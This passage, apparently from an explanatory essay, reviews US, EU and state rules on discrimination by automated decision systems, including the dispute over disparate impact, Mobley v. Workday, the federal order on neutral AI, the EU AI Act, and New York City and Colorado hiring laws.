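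On 1 July, former EEOC leaders, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. They point out that since 1964 Title VII has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, wording that doesn't require a motive. They object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined, and offers no evidence that the disparate impact doctrine pushes employers into decisions based on race. They also call the doctrine one of the few legal guardrails on automated hiring, and warn that employers could now use AI tools without checking them against the needs of the job.

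The critics have the stronger argument about existing law. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court held Duke Power liable despite a finding that the company had not intended to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that Duke Power, which had segregated its jobs by race, presented at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, but the Court's stated reasoning was about consequences. The worry about pressure is more reasonable, since New Haven did give in to it. But the city then lost in court, which suggests that courts could already restrain employers that overreact.

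The opinion binds neither courts nor private applicants, who can still sue. By mid-July no court had taken up its interpretation, according to the National Law Review. Federal agencies have acted on it more quickly:

- A second opinion, dated 12 June, concluded that the main federal law on credit discrimination doesn't authorise disparate-impact claims at all, as de Kervor and Levine report. For the bank described earlier, this matters more than the opinion on employment.
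- The EEOC withdrew its guidance on voluntary affirmative action on 30 June. On 28 October the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on how employers use arrest and conviction records.
- The federal personnel office, OPM, removed the 1978 guidelines from its own hiring rules. The EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind them entirely to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

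Some states are moving the other way. Illinois legislators approved a bill that bans disparate-impact discrimination, HR Dive reported.

### Mobley v. Workday

The main American test of these ideas on machine learning systems is a private lawsuit. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him and applicants like him. He originally claimed both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, according to the court's order in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024). Judge Rita Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claim but let the disparate impact claim proceed, according to *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, an article from the University of Miami Law Review. She also found it plausible that Workday counts as an employer under the discrimination statutes, although its customers do the hiring.

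In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed people over 40 to join the age claim as a group. Workday argued that the federal age law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring claims for disparate impact, and two federal appeals courts elsewhere have taken that view, HR Dive notes. Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal early. On 22 June 2026 she had also allowed claims under California's discrimination law and the federal disability law to go ahead. According to MLex's *US judge finds Workday must face Calif. discrimination claims* (2026), she held that California law could protect applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from California.

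These rulings mean only that the claims are plausible enough to pursue. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the company's latest filings, made on 10 November. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and Workday wants the judge to break up the group. It also opposes wider classes for race, sex, age and disability, which it says could include millions of applicants. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

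Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined the lawsuit. It also says that applicants report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. That comparison shows little about the software's effect, because people who get the job rarely join such a suit. Comparing the rejection rates of older and younger applicants at the two kinds of employer would be much more informative.

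The applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over contain no ages. Leaving a trait out of the records may help a company show that it didn't use the trait, but it also makes an unequal effect much harder to prove.

The Justice Department's opinion may not help Workday much with the largest group, whose claims concern age. It expressly excludes age claims because the Constitution doesn't treat age as it treats race. Still, the government seems to favor Workday's side more than it did earlier in the case, when the EEOC supported Mobley and cited guidance on hiring software that it later deleted.

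### Ideological neutrality in federal AI

A separate order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, covers the language models that federal agencies buy. Models must be ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking", which includes indicating uncertainty. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma.

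The White House budget office told agencies in December 2025 how to apply the order. Agencies must put both principles into contracts for language models and ask vendors for documents such as the model's acceptable-use policy and a summary of its training and limits. They must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Vendors don't usually have to reveal a model's weights, so enforcement depends largely on what they disclose. They can submit published tests of even-handedness, like those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

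Few people would object to a truthful model, but the demand for neutrality is harder to satisfy because the order counts ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as dogma. Whether employers discriminate without realising it is partly a question of fact, so a model that avoided the subject to seem neutral could fail to be truthful.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union regulates AI by use. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned a short list of practices. These include:

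- predicting whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits;
- scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified or unrelated harm;
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or political opinions;
- identifying people by face in public in real time for law enforcement, with exceptions for serious cases.

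The ban on predicting crime may not cover a score like COMPAS, because the score also draws on a person's criminal record. The ban generally doesn't cover software that forecasts crime by place, as PredPol did.

The act permits other sensitive uses but labels them high-risk. The list covers recruitment, credit scoring, life and health insurance, education, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts, so it would include the bank's system and probably Amsterdam's Smart Check. Providers of these systems must examine their data for bias, document how the system works and design it so that a person can oversee it. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. The act doesn't specify which fairness measure they should equalise. The duty of oversight may achieve little by itself, since people in the experiment described earlier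 often followed biased hiring recommendations.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The bans remain in force, but there is no evidence yet of how the high-risk rules work in practice.

### New York City and Colorado

New York City has enforced a law on hiring software since July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor check it every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group, which would give 0.6 in the example above. The employer must publish this figure but does not have to improve it. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

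Few employers seem to comply. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The others weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

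Colorado's more ambitious 2024 law required developers and users of systems that make important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including unlawful unequal effects. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then turned to a narrower approach based on notice, correction of errors and human review. Neither version has been in force long enough for its effects to be known. Connecticut chose a simpler rule. Mills reports that since October 2026, employers there can't use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim.

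### The values behind the rules

Each of these rules comes close to one of the philosophical views but departs from it somewhere.

| Rule | Closest view | Where they part |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on unequal treatment | A score should mean the same for everyone | It can forbid using race even when that would make a score better calibrated |
| Disparate impact | Decisions shouldn't build on past injustice | An accurate, job-related system can survive even if injustice caused the gap |
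| The Justice Department's reading | Only publicly justifiable standards may be imposed | It depends on a colour-blind principle that many reasonable people reject |
| Order on federal AI | Only publicly justifiable standards may be imposed | It takes sides on which ideas are dogma |
| EU bans | Some decisions shouldn't rest on prediction | Most risk scores remain legal |
| New York City's audits | People affected should know which measure applies and what it shows | It gives them no say in the measure |

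None of the rules requires equal false positive rates, the measure that ProPublica made famous. Disparate impact is the most useful rule for someone who wants errors to count equally for every group, but it compares how often each group is selected, not how often its members are wrongly rejected.

Some limits apply under all of these rules and views. An institution may not mark people down out of hostility to their race or sex, whether through a manager or through a program that copies the manager's decisions. A score must also have a real connection to the decision. Even the Justice Department would leave employers liable for arbitrary requirements with an unequal effect, and a bank that cares only about profit has no use for a score that doesn't predict repayment. The dispute is about how to prove the connection, since the department would accept a plausible one where the 1978 guidelines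 call for a study. An institution that buys software is still responsible for its decisions, and Mobley's case will help decide whether the vendor shares that responsibility.

The rules conflict most directly over whether an institution should count its results by group. New York City requires employers to do so, and the European Union allows it. In its opinion, the Justice Department treats the pressure to count as part of the problem, although it still accepts statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination. An employer that keeps no such figures may avoid one kind of lawsuit but will find it harder to show that its system treats people fairly.
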